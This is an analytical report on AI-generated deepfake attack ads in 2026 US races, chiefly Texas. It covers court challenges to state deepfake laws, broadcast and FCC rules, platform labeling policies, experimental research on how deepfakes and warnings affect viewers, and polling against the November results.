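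The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, upheld her decision on February 9, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported that Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed before asking for an injunction, which undercut her claim of urgency. MLex's *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (2026) described a ruling on whether the trial judge had abused her discretion. Neither court decided whether the ban violates the First Amendment.

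X sued separately in 2025, in *X Corp. v. Ellison*. Provinzino paused X's constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal ended but let X argue that Section 230 overrides the law, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). X lost that argument on December 3, 2025. Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* reported that the company had not shown the law could harm it. According to FindLaw, Provinzino thought X was unlikely to spread a deepfake with the reckless disregard that the law requires. She has made no reported ruling on X's constitutional claims since the appeal ended.

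This record gives supporters of bans little reason for confidence. In 2014, in *281 Care Committee v. Arneson*, the Eighth Circuit struck down another Minnesota law, which had banned knowingly false statements about ballot questions. That precedent binds Provinzino. The state can argue that a deepfake law is narrower because it covers only realistic fakes of real people, but the law will face strict scrutiny once someone at real risk of prosecution brings a timely challenge.

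### The New York complaint

A 2024 New York law requires anyone who knowingly publishes "materially deceptive media" in a political communication to label it, with an exception for satire and parody. The label must state that the media "has been manipulated", and in a video it must stay on screen throughout.

The Republican candidate for governor in 2026, Bruce Blakeman, used AI often. In May he posted a *South Park*-style cartoon mocking the energy policies of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. The figures were obviously drawings, but they spoke in realistic voices and said things neither politician had said. A listener could have thought the campaign had put real recordings over a cartoon.

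The video had no AI notice. When City & State, a New York politics magazine, asked about it, Blakeman's spokeswoman Madison Spanodemos said it was satire and "requires no legal disclaimer". She said the campaign had added one anyway because it had "absolutely nothing to hide". City & State (2026) reported that the campaign had added "Made with AI" only to the post on X and left the video unchanged. Any copy that someone downloaded and shared would therefore lack the label. Sarah Steiner, an election lawyer, told the magazine that a campaign cannot simply attach the word parody to something controversial.

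In August Jay Jacobs, the chair of the state Democratic Party, wrote to the State Board of Elections asking it to act. He accused Blakeman of manipulating Hochul's image "to say and do things that she has not" and of labeling his ads inconsistently. Newsday found that many of the ads with AI-generated people had a notice at the end, but others had none, including a June video of Blakeman and Hochul playing basketball. Even a notice at the end would not be enough if the exception for satire did not apply.

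Jacobs also argued that the state could not let a campaign "pull down public matching funds" to pay for illegal ads, according to City & State's *State Democratic Party files formal complaint over Blakeman’s AI use* (2026). New York matches small donations to candidates with public funds, and Blakeman had received millions of dollars after suing to get into the program. The argument was shrewd because losing public money would hurt a campaign far more than an order to add a label.

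But Jacobs was not a neutral complainant. Hochul herself had been seeking new rules on AI in political content since January (Justin, 2026, *Albany Wants AI Use Flagged in Election Ads*). The letter also let Democrats call Blakeman a lawbreaker for the rest of the campaign, whether or not the board agreed. Goodwin's complaint against Patrick had a similar political use in Texas a month later.

Newsday reported that a board spokesperson declined to comment on the complaint, and that the state's election enforcement division did not respond when the paper asked whether it had investigated any violation of the law. By early December, no outcome was known and no court had interpreted the exception for satire, so the main question in the dispute, whether a cartoon with a convincing fake voice qualifies, is still open.

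### What kind of law could survive

The safest law would ban false statements about when, where and how to vote, which are easy to check and can directly cause someone to lose their vote. Mendez suggested such a ban, along with one on false speech that actually intimidates voters or interferes with voting. Neither Paxton's ad nor Patrick's mentioned voting procedure, so the first ban would not cover either ad.

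Among laws that would reach attack ads, a narrow labeling rule has the best chance of surviving in court. It should cover only realistic footage in paid ads, exempt satire, and require a readable notice that leaves the rest of the picture visible. If the law lets candidates sue, only the person shown in the video should have that right, not every viewer. Mendez favoured a similar limit because it would bring the law closer to defamation law.

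The strongest support for a rule requiring AI labels is *Citizens United v. FEC*, the 2010 decision that freed corporations to spend on elections. Eight of the nine justices also upheld the requirement that political ads name their sponsor, under an easier test than strict scrutiny. California argued that AI labels deserve the same treatment, but Mendez disagreed, partly because satirists are doing creative work and Ninth Circuit precedent applies strict scrutiny even to simple transparency rules for noncommercial speech. However, a campaign's paid attack ad is much closer to the ads in *Citizens United* than to Kohls's comedy, and a court elsewhere could reasonably accept the comparison.

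New York's law meets only some of these conditions. It requires actual knowledge and exempts satire, which California's did not fully do. But its label must be at least as large as any other text in the video, and requirements like that were part of why courts struck down the laws in California and Hawaii.

The table assumes that each state's law covered the race and that both ads came out on the same dates as in Texas.

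| Law | Status | Paxton's "King James" ad | Patrick's football ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2839 | Struck down | Probably illegal; legal as satire only with a large label | Satire, but still needs a large label |
| Hawaii, Act 191 | Struck down | Legal only with a large notice throughout | Probably not covered, if no reasonable viewer would believe it |
| Minnesota's ban | In force | Within the 90-day window and realistic, so at real risk | Within the window, but probably too cartoonish |
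| New York's label rule | In force | Its brief, small label would not be enough, unless it counts as satire | Probably exempt as satire |

Of these laws, probably only California's would have applied to Patrick, and it would have required him to label his joke. Paxton would have had to change his notice in New York and might have faced prosecution in Minnesota. The narrow rule most likely to survive in court would have much the same effect as New York's law but would require a smaller label.

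The wording of that label would matter as much as its size. Unlike "Made with AI", Hawaii's notice would have told a voter watching Talarico read from a mock Bible that the speech "did not occur". That wording would still have been slightly misleading about the podcast remark, which Talarico really made.

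## What television stations and online platforms may refuse or must label

In the Texas races, a television station had to run a realistic deepfake of an opponent if a candidate bought the airtime, but it could refuse a musical parody from an advocacy group. A social media company could refuse both.

### Why a station must run a candidate's ad

Section 315 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 USC 315) gives a station "no power of censorship" over a broadcast by a legally qualified candidate, roughly someone who has announced a run and qualified for the ballot. The ban applies when the candidate "uses" the station, which the FCC takes to mean an appearance by voice or picture. The Advocate reported that Paxton appears on screen to approve the ad "King James". If he bought television time for it, stations had to run it as he delivered it and could not cut "Let there be six genders" or demand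 a larger AI notice.

The AI-generated depiction of Talarico did not count as his use of the station, because the FCC counts only favorable appearances. But Paxton's own appearance entitled Talarico to "equal opportunities", which a station that sells time to one candidate must offer to the others running for the same office.

Candidates for federal office can also insist on buying "reasonable amounts of time" from broadcasters, according to the FCC's summary of the law in the Federal Register (2024). State candidates have no such right, so a Texas station could have refused all ads in the lieutenant governor's race. Once it sold time to Goodwin, though, it would have had to sell time to Patrick too. Patrick would also have had to appear in the football ad for the law to bar stations from censoring it, and no report mentions him in it.

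Courts have read the ban on censoring candidates' ads strictly. In 1992 Daniel Becker, a congressional candidate in Georgia, wanted to show graphic footage of abortions in his ads, and the FCC later said stations could move such ads to late at night. A federal appeals court overruled the agency in 1996, partly because candidates might soften their message to get a better time slot. If a station can't move a candidate's ad to protect children, it is very unlikely to be allowed to reject one for using AI.

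The same ban protects stations from defamation suits. In *Farmers Union v. WDAY* (1959), a Senate candidate in North Dakota had used his airtime to accuse a farmers' organization of conspiring with his opponents to set up a communist state. The organization sued the station. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the station could not delete defamatory material from the speech and was not liable for it, even under state law. The majority thought it unfair to punish a station for words it had no power to remove. Four justices dissented on liability because they did not think Congress had meant to displace state libel law.

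Talarico could have sued Paxton over "King James", but not a station that ran it as a candidate's ad. The 2019 Texas law would not have applied to the station either, because it covers only people who create the video.

### Ads from outside groups

Citizens for Sanity is not a candidate, so section 315 did not protect its ads. Stations could have refused the group's *Sound of Music* parody, asked for evidence, or required an AI label. The group bought television time for the parody in Texas, and the ad had no disclaimer, so at least some stations apparently accepted it without asking for one.

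A station that accepts an outside group's ad can also be liable for it. Talarico would still have to prove that the station knew the ad was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Campaigns therefore send stations letters with evidence against an ad, so that a station that keeps running it can't claim it had no warning. In 2020 Donald Trump's campaign sued WJFW, a small Wisconsin station, over an ad by the Democratic group Priorities USA that spliced his speeches so that he seemed to call the coronavirus a hoax. The case ended without a judgment against the station.

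Talarico could have cited his public opposition to gender reassignment surgery for minors in such a letter, but there is no report that he sent one. A station's freedom to refuse an ad was more useful to him than the threat of a lawsuit, because a defamation claim over the song would have been weak. *Hustler v. Falwell* protects parody that nobody would take as fact.

But stations have a financial reason to accept outside groups' ads. In the 60 days before a general election, candidates pay a station's lowest rate for a given type of airtime, while outside groups generally pay market rates. The Advocate, citing Reuters, reported in September that the pro-Trump group MAGA Inc. planned to spend at least $10 million in Texas, half of it on attacking Talarico.

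The law therefore gives stations less control over "King James" than over the song, though "King James" was more likely to mislead. The rule is reasonable because a station owner who could edit candidates' ads could use that power to favor one candidate. But Congress wrote it long before candidates could use AI to make an opponent appear to give a speech he never gave.

### The FCC's proposed AI notice

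The FCC tried to get around this problem in July 2024 by proposing that stations add a notice to AI ads instead of rejecting them. It adopted the proposal for public comment by a 3–2 party-line vote, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Federal Register sets out what a station would have had to do:

1. When it agreed to sell time for a political ad, tell the buyer about the rule and ask whether the ad contained AI-generated content.
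2. If the answer was yes, announce this just before or during the ad. On television the notice could be spoken, or shown with the same minimum size and duration as a candidate's written approval.
3. Put the same notice in its online political file, the public record of who has bought political time.

The standard wording was "This message contains information generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence." The rule would not have banned anything. It would have covered candidates and issue groups, federal and state races, and cable and satellite operators for the channels they program themselves.

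Both "King James" and the *Sound of Music* parody would have needed the notice on television. It would have been easier to read than Paxton's small, brief text but hardly more informative, because viewers still could not tell from it whether the candidate spoke the words. The proposed definition also covered any computer-generated image, audio or video that depicts a person or event, even if it could not deceive anyone, so an ad with a synthetic crowd in the background might have needed the same notice as one with a synthetic Talarico.

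FIRE (2024) objected that the notices would probably mislead viewers and that political opponents would manipulate the complaint process. The FCC had left the complaint problem open, asking what a station should do if a "credible third party" contradicted the ad's buyer. In a close race, that third party would usually be the other campaign. FIRE also argued that the rule would put stations in a dilemma because they must run political ads without alteration. This argument is weaker because the FCC could have said that a notice it required was not censorship, though a station that added one voluntarily would take a greater risk.

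Sean Cooksey, then the FEC's chairman, told the FCC that parts of the plan fell within his agency's "exclusive jurisdiction" and would "sow chaos among political campaigns", according to ABC News' *FCC pursues new rules for AI in political ads*. Radio Online's *NAB Pans FCC's Proposed AI Disclaimer for Political Ads* reported that the National Association of Broadcasters warned of unintended consequences.

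Carr, the commissioner who called the plan partisan in his dissent, also objected that the FCC's power covers only broadcast, cable and satellite, so an ad would have a government notice on television but none on a streaming service or social media site. S&P Global (2024) quoted a lawyer at the firm Perkins Coie who thought advertisers might move online to avoid the notice. The Texas ads support Carr's point about this gap, since Patrick's known posts were on social media, where the rule would not have applied. But the gap is a poor reason to leave television ads unlabeled.

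By October, Carr did not expect a rule before the presidential election (Neenan, 2024, *AI in Political Ads Rule Unlikely Before Election*). Trump won and made Carr the FCC's chairman in January 2025. The agency is not known to have taken any further step on the proposal, and a formal withdrawal is unconfirmed. The FCC's 2026 dispute over political ads concerned broadcast rates. The Supreme Court left in place FCC guidance that gives party committees access to cheaper rates, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court sides with Republicans in fight over broadcast ad rates*.

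### What the platforms require

Section 315 does not apply to online platforms. Section 230, which a court relied on to strike down California's AB 2655, also generally protects them whether they leave a user's post up or take it down. Stations have immunity only for ads they cannot refuse, but platforms can refuse ads and keep their immunity, so they mostly set their own rules.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has the most detailed rules. Its *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* requires advertisers to disclose photorealistic images or video, or realistic-sounding audio, that use AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not, or a realistic event that never happened. If Meta finds that an advertiser failed to make a required disclosure, it rejects the ad, and it may penalize repeat offenders. The policy states no exemption for satire, though it would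 not cover an obvious drawing with an unrealistic voice.

In 2026 Meta narrowed this policy from anything "digitally created or altered" to only material from "third-party generative AI tools", so a clip deceptively edited by hand no longer clearly needs a disclosure. On June 1 Meta also began detecting AI in ads automatically, but the resulting "AI info" label appears behind a three-dot menu, which a voter scrolling past a fake speech is unlikely to open. A Meta help page says the label sometimes also appears beside the word "Sponsored".

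Meta (2026) also requires people to label unpaid posts that contain photorealistic AI video or realistic AI audio. It blocks new political ads in the last week of a US campaign because there may not be time to contest new claims, but ads that appeared at least once before then can keep running. "King James" would have met that condition if Paxton had bought space for it in September.

The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, found the company's system for labeling AI video "neither robust nor comprehensive enough" for the amount of such material. The system relied on users to disclose AI themselves or on someone to refer the post to Meta's policy team. The board was also concerned by reports that Meta labeled only part of the output of its own AI tools. It made these criticisms in May, shortly before Meta began automatically detecting AI in ads, but automatic detection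 in ads does not fix the problem for unpaid posts.

Google's rules cover ads that feature federal or state candidates, according to its *Political content*, so they would have applied to both September ads if the campaigns had paid to show them on YouTube. Google's *Update to our policy on Disclosure requirements for synthetic content (July 2024)* (2024) requires advertisers to tick a box if an election ad contains altered or synthetic content that "inauthentically depicts real or realistic-looking people or events". Google then generates the label for ads within videos and in mobile feeds and Shorts, and leaves advertisers to label ads in other formats, according to Search Engine Land's *Google tightens disclosure rules for synthetic content in political ads*. Google's *Updates to Political content policy (September 2023)* (2023) exempts changes that are "inconsequential to the claims made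 in the ad". This test is better than the FCC's because it would distinguish a synthetic Talarico from a touched-up background.

X forbids some deceptive media but has no general disclosure requirement. Users may not "deceptively share synthetic or manipulated media that are likely to cause harm", and X may label posts that do. The company's earlier policy, Twitter's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023), exempted memes and satire that did not cause significant confusion. X later merged that policy into X's *Authenticity* (2025) and told California that it had not changed any of the language. In March 2026, X began requiring disclosure, but only for AI videos of armed conflict by creators who share in its revenue, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026).

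TikTok has refused paid political ads since 2019, so its AI rules matter mainly for unpaid posts. EU DisinfoLab (2023) compared five platforms in late 2023 and found that only TikTok and Facebook mentioned AI directly in their disinformation policies.

| Platform | Paid political ads | Who applies the label | Satire | Unpaid posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Must disclose realistic AI depictions | Meta, after disclosure or detection | No stated exemption | Must label realistic AI video and audio |
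| Google and YouTube | Must disclose realistic synthetic content | Google or the advertiser, depending on format | No stated exemption in its 2023 and 2024 notices | YouTube asks uploaders to disclose realistic AI |
| X | Separate AI disclosure duty unconfirmed | X, if it chooses | Exempt unless it causes significant confusion | No general duty; harmful deception banned |
| TikTok | Not accepted | Not applicable to ads | Unconfirmed | Users must label realistic AI scenes |

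### Labels and removals in practice

No report on either September ad mentions a label added by a platform. The small text in "King James" came from Paxton's campaign. Copies of the ad were on X, which did not require a label, and on YouTube, which would have expected the uploader to disclose the use of AI. It is unconfirmed whether the campaign did so. YouTube had shown an AI disclosure notice on one of Jasmine Crockett's AI videos during the primary campaign.

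Meta's policy applied more clearly to the Citizens for Sanity ads, because the group paid to show them on Facebook. Tuquero described the Talarico in them as lifelike, so they appear to have needed a disclosure even though they were jokes. Her figures on their reach came from Meta's Ad Library, a public archive that keeps political ads for seven years, but she did not report whether the group had declared its use of AI. Most of the ads were still on the group's X profile on June 22, about two weeks after it began posting them.

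Patrick's ads are the only ones in this group known to have been taken down, probably by his own campaign. Leggio wrote that they "have since been deleted from Patrick's X account", which doesn't identify who deleted them. But when X orders a user to delete a post, it normally leaves a public notice, and nobody reported one. Goodwin's spokeswoman treated the removal as Patrick's own act, and his spokesman did not blame X when he defended the ads. X had also spent the previous year challenging state laws against political deepfakes in court, and its satire exemption would have given it an easy reason to leave the football ad up.

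The San Antonio Current reported that Patrick posted the ad on his social media "accounts", plural. If one of them was on Facebook or Instagram, Meta's rule on unpaid posts may have required a label, depending on how realistic the video looked and sounded. It is unconfirmed whether he also deleted the ad from his other accounts.

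## What such ads do to voters: experiments, polls and the Texas result

No published experiment is known to have tested "King James" or Patrick's football ad, so the evidence on how AI attack ads affect voters comes from studies of other videos. Such an ad could mislead viewers into thinking the footage is real, as lawmakers who want labels or bans usually assume it does. It could also lower viewers' opinion of the target, reduce support for the sponsor, or make people doubt genuine footage. Each effect can occur without the others, and several experiments found that a video hurt its target even when viewers knew it was fake.

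### Whether viewers take the footage for real

Researchers at Utah Valley University asked 632 Americans how they would vote on an invented ballot measure. Each person then watched one of four videos arguing for or against it, two real and two synthetic, and answered again. Almost 60% of those who saw a deepfake said it was real, while only half of those who saw a real video said the same, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026). The most confident participants were three times as likely to be wrong. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the evidence, cites earlier research that also found people overestimate their ability to spot deepfakes.

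Texas voters had an easier task than the Utah participants, who judged a speaker on an unfamiliar measure with no news coverage to help them. Many Texans had seen Talarico before, and a mock Bible is a strong hint that something is wrong. The conversational half of Paxton's ad is closer to the Utah test because it shows a realistic speaker calmly stating an opinion.

Strange content does seem to give a fake away. Michael Hameleers and three colleagues showed more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults either a genuine political speech or a deepfake. The American deepfake had Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the U.S. Capitol rioters, and the Dutch one had Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants. According to Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, participants in both countries found the deepfakes far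 less believable than the genuine speeches. Viewers would probably have doubted Goodwin's happiness tax too, but Paxton's writers stayed much closer to what their target had really said.

It is less clear that video deceives people better than older kinds of misinformation. Two experiments from autumn 2020, with 5,724 participants, found little evidence that deepfakes were uniquely able to fool voters, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. Participants mostly doubted scandals that reflected badly on their own party, whatever the format. But the video tools of 2020 were crude by 2026 standards.

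A later study found that better-made fakes had some advantage. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested invented political scandals on 443 people, using text, synthetic audio and homemade deepfake video. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reported that about 6% of those who read a text version later falsely remembered the event, compared with 14% for audio or video deepfakes and 25% for a deepfake made with a paid service. In some cases, the deepfakes reduced participants' stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%. But they were not consistently more effective than text, and for one of the two scandals they had no effect on political attitudes.

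### What a fake does to its target

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) is the closest test of whether a warning cancels a deepfake's effect. It reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, Americans watched a secretly filmed video of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting to taking a bribe. In the third, British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. The researchers made a real and a deepfake version of each confession from the same script.

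Some participants first read a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the second experiment, others read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. A control group in the first two experiments watched a version of the bribery video in which background noise hid the confession. The table gives the share of each group who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

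| Experiment and video | No warning | General reminder | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: deepfake | Not tested | Not tested | 53% |
| 2: deepfake | 86% | 62% | 47% |
| 2: real video | 90% | 82% | 66% |
| 3: deepfake | 88% | Not tested | 56% |
| 3: real video | 83% | Not tested | 79% |

In the control groups the figure was 10% to 12%, so the specific warning removed roughly half of the deepfake's effect in the second experiment. On a seven-point scale of guilt, warned viewers and the control group differed by 0.96 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.60 in the second. Psychologists usually call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

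Some of the warned viewers may have disbelieved the warning, so the researchers looked separately at those who accepted that the video was fake. Of these viewers, 54% in the first experiment and half in the third still relied on the video to conclude that Carter was guilty.

A less alarming possible explanation is that some participants answered as if asked about a character in a film, where viewers accept that a man committed a crime although an actor plays him. Carter existed only inside the experiment, and participants knew almost nothing about him beyond the video. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this explanation out. The groups in the second experiment were also small, with 34 to 48 people each, and participants answered straight after watching.

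Spearing, Norgard and colleagues tested a similar idea on much larger groups in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026). In the first of two experiments, 1,250 British adults read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then saw a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. Half of these viewers had read a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false". The warning accounted for about 13% of the variation in how guilty viewers thought the politician was, a substantial effect. Even so, warned viewers thought him guiltier than people who had never seen the video.

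That warning was stronger than anything in the Texas ads. It filled the screen for at least five seconds before the video started and told people to doubt the accusation as well as the footage. Paxton's label was small and brief and mentioned only AI-generated "video content". If the stronger warning undid only part of the damage, Paxton's label probably did very little to help Talarico.

Cailin O'Connor told Axios that viewers who see a public figure "saying something bad or doing something bad" in an AI attack ad may keep negative feelings about that person even when they recognise the ad as synthetic. The Hameleers experiment supports her prediction. Participants doubted the videos of two real politicians, Pelosi and Buma, but still thought less of both. Fact-checks made the videos even less believable but didn't repair either politician's reputation.

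But the damage had largely faded by the end of the experiment, about a week later. "King James" came out eight weeks before election day, and Patrick's posts disappeared more than six weeks before. If the effect of real ads fades as quickly, a single viewing in early September would have had almost no effect on a vote in November. A campaign can counter this by repeating an ad. American participants who saw the Pelosi video twice thought even less of her, though they did not find it more believable.

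The drop was also largest among people who had already liked the politician, because opponents had little respect left to lose. In Texas, then, an AI ad might have made some of Talarico's supporters think less of him without changing many votes. The videos didn't change participants' views on the issues. Americans who watched the fake Pelosi video, for example, did not become more sympathetic to the riot.

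Paxton could have used genuine clips of Talarico instead. The Utah study found no statistically significant difference in how much real and synthetic videos changed opinions, though with about 160 people per video it could have missed a modest one. Nothing in the result suggests that a synthetic Talarico would have persuaded more people than the real one saying similar things.

### What labels do to the message

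Experiments on ordinary AI labels have found weaker effects than those on deepfake warnings. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a news article about a proposed policy to a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people. Participants rated the article as less accurate when it had an AI label, but the label had little other effect. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) measured people's support for a policy before and after they read an AI-written argument for it. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the argument, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Most participants believed what they were told, but the argument was about equally persuasive in all three groups.

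Both studies used text about policies, and an argument can be sound whoever wrote it. A video of Talarico is different because its force depends on whether he said the words. A voter who learns that AI made the pictures still has to work out whether he said them.

The American Association of Political Consultants Foundation tested AI labels on a mock video ad for a mayoral candidate. Its researchers filmed one version normally and made another with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions. They showed each version with and without the words "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and viewers recorded their reactions as they watched. Approval of the message "declined sharply" when the notice appeared, even in the version that contained no AI, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*.

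In smaller type, many viewers missed the notice. A campaign can therefore avoid most of the harm of a clear label by using a faint one, so ad sponsors have good reason to choose tiny text, as Paxton did, when the law lets them set the size. The study's sponsor has an interest in this result, since its members make ads and would prefer lighter labeling rules.

### Whether the sponsor pays a price

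Sarah Kreps thought Paxton risked "conflating himself with all this AI backlash", and there was plenty of backlash. No Texas poll is known to have asked about AI in campaign ads. The Texas Lyceum (2025) included a section on AI in its statewide poll, but it is unconfirmed whether any question concerned campaigns. The nearest Texas evidence comes from the Texas Politics Project, which polls the state for the University of Texas and found resistance to data centers in both June and August 2026.

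In a Marist survey in March 2026, 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). A Siena University and New York Times poll in May found that 16% of registered voters thought AI was mostly good and 35% mostly bad. Republicans, the voters Paxton most needed to keep, were less hostile to AI (22% mostly good, 27% mostly bad) than Democrats (14% and 42%).

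A voter can despise AI ads and still oppose banning them. FIRE's *Voters want AI political speech protected* (2025) reported strong support for putting free speech first when writing AI rules, though FIRE, which commissioned the survey, also campaigns for that position.

The best evidence on whether voters punish the sponsor comes from Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*. They surveyed 1,199 Americans about different campaign uses of AI. About 72% said deepfakes attacking an opponent worried them, and 68% thought such deepfakes broke the norms of campaigning. In another study of 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents, they told some participants about deceptive AI use by candidates of one party or the other. People disapproved of it, even by their own side, but opinion of the responsible party did not fall meaningfully among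 its supporters, its opponents or independents.

Support for controlling AI did rise. In a separate experiment with 1,985 people, 38% of those who had read about deceptive uses favoured a complete halt to AI development and use, compared with 29% of the control group. A campaign can thus keep the benefit of a deepfake while the AI industry faces some of the backlash.

The results fit Paxton's case imperfectly. Participants read short descriptions in June 2024 instead of watching ads. They also rated parties, whose reputations hardly depend on one candidate's conduct, so voters might still have thought less of Paxton himself. An older experiment by New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which used ads for fictional candidates, suggests that they could. The center's director, Scott Brennen, told Marketplace (2024) that a label on an attack ad hurt the attacker but not the target.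 The two findings can be reconciled, because viewers had no loyalty to an invented candidate and so no reason to excuse him.

FiftyPlusOne also argued that AI ads might make voters doubt the accusation itself. It reasoned that viewers who realise a singing Talarico is synthetic become more sceptical that he holds the views in the song, and remain sceptical when a more credible ad makes the same claim. The argument relies on the consultants' study, in which viewers reacted to a visible notice. The Citizens for Sanity song had no notice, so viewers would have had to spot the AI themselves.

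The article also suggested that such videos serve mainly to excite online supporters, who share them and give money. If so, it made sense to release "King James" during a party convention, and changes in voting intention are the wrong measure of the ad's success.

Political consultants are more likely to consider AI ads ethical if they are labeled. In one survey by their association, 68% of Republican consultants said it was ethical to make an entire ad with AI if the campaign disclosed it, but only 20% said so if it did not. Among Democratic consultants, the figures were 56% and 11%.

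### Trust in genuine footage

Nate Persily, who co-directs the Stanford Law AI Initiative, told Axios that he worried more about bad actors dismissing something real as another deepfake than about people believing fakes. Researchers call the benefit of such false denials the "liar's dividend".

Clark and Lewandowsky tested a version of it by telling some participants that a real confession was fake. In the bribery experiment, the false warning reduced the share who relied on the real video from 90% to 66%. In the vegan influencer experiment, it made no significant difference, and participants mostly did not believe it. So a false denial can work, but not reliably. The warnings also appeared to come from a neutral platform, while a politician who calls a real video a deepfake has an obvious motive for doing so.

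The general reminder that deepfakes exist didn't make participants more likely to say that the video was fake, but it made them less willing to convict Carter, even when the video was real. News coverage of AI ads contains the same reminder. If Texas voters reacted similarly, Paxton may have made it easier to doubt the authentic clips of Talarico that his own campaign had used all summer.

Suspicion can also spread to outlets that publish real photographs. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image. Many thought the real photograph was AI-generated. Those who believed an image was AI-generated rated the outlet's quality about ten percentage points lower, even when the photograph was real. The study did not randomly assign these beliefs, so some participants may have already distrusted the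 outlet.

The evidence on trust in government is more limited. *False failures, real distrust* reported an experiment with a deepfake about an infrastructure failure. Among about 300 American participants, those who saw it distrusted the government slightly more than those who did not, by 0.24 standard deviations. A similar group in Singapore showed no change. Jungherr and colleagues found that reading about deceptive AI in campaigns did not significantly affect whether Americans thought elections were fair.

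Some of the most serious predictions are about slow changes that a survey lasting a few minutes cannot detect. Persily also expected people to care less about what is true as they saw more artificial media. Ernesto Calvo, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that AI videos would in the long term "desensitize voters to the importance of factually accurate information". Kreps said that constant vigilance is tiring and could lead people to assume that content is fake until someone proves otherwise. The Utah participants who failed to recognise genuine videos give her prediction some support, but nobody measured whether they were tired or guessing.

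One anecdote from Texas supports Persily's argument. In 2024, voters told Dade Phelan that they did not believe Trump had really endorsed his opponent. No candidate in the two 2026 races is known to have dismissed real footage as a deepfake.

### The polls and the November result

Talarico defeated Paxton on November 3, and Goodwin defeated Patrick, who conceded late that night, according to Vasquez (2026) in *Vikki Goodwin defeats Dan Patrick in Texas lieutenant governor race*. The certified vote totals for both races are unconfirmed.

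Most of the known polls come from before the ads. The Texas Politics Project's *June Poll Finds a Competitive U.S. Senate race in Texas* (2026) put Paxton one point ahead, a lead it called statistically indistinguishable from a tie. FOX 4's *Paxton vs. Talarico* (2026) reported that Patrick had a comfortable lead in the same survey. Talarico moved ahead of Paxton in July, according to FOX 4's *New poll gives Talarico slight lead over Paxton, shows governor’s race tied* (2026), and Audacy's *Talarico holds edge over Paxton in fourth consecutive poll* (2026) reported a run of polls with Talarico ahead. The Texas Politics Project (2026) also had him leading in August.

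Talarico's largest lead among these polls is in FOX 4's *Talarico leads Paxton as Texas voters rank affordability top concern, poll finds* (2026). That poll came from Texas Public Opinion Research, which calls itself nonpartisan but is run by Luke Warford, a former Democratic candidate. For lieutenant governor, FOX 26 Houston's *Patrick trails Democrat in Texas lieutenant governor’s race, new poll says* (2026) and FOX 4's *New polling shows Texas Republicans leading in several key statewide races* reported contradictory results within about a month of each other.

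| Race | Poll dates, 2026 | Pollster or outlet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | June 5–12 | Texas Politics Project | Paxton 43%, Talarico 42% |
| Senate | July 23–26 | Fox News | Talarico 51%, Paxton 48% |
| Senate | Reported in August | Texas A&M University | Talarico 47%, Paxton 43% |
| Senate | August 5–13 | Texas Politics Project | Talarico 42%, Paxton 39% |
| Senate | August 21–24 | Texas Public Opinion Research | Talarico 48%, Paxton 42% |
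| Lieutenant governor | June 5–12 | Texas Politics Project | Patrick 43%, Goodwin 36% |
| Lieutenant governor | July 27–30 | Texas A&M Bush School | Goodwin 48%, Patrick 46% |
| Lieutenant governor | Late August | Reported by FOX 4 | Patrick 47%, Goodwin 41% |
| Lieutenant governor | October, after the ads | Reported by San Angelo LIVE! | Goodwin ahead |

Comparable figures for the Senate race after "King James" are unconfirmed. Earlier polls show that Talarico had taken the lead by late July, six weeks before the ad came out, so the ad did not cause Paxton to fall behind.

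The polls in Goodwin's race appear to show a larger shift. Patrick led by six points shortly before his football ad and trailed in October, but he had also trailed by two points in July, before the ad. The July poll had only 619 respondents, so chance alone could have moved the gap by nearly eight points in either direction. Even two 1,000-person polls cannot reliably detect a change in a lead of less than about eight points, and one online video would be very unlikely to have an effect that large.

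### Other explanations for the result

Greg Abbott's defeat is the best reason not to blame Patrick's loss on his ads. In June, Abbott led Gina Hinojosa by seven points, the same as Patrick's lead over Goodwin. Abbott also lost, and *Texas election results* (Vasquez, 2026) reported his concession. A general swing to the Democrats could have beaten both men even if Patrick's football videos had no effect. The comparison is imperfect because Patrick's ad also used Hinojosa's likeness, though she was not its main target.

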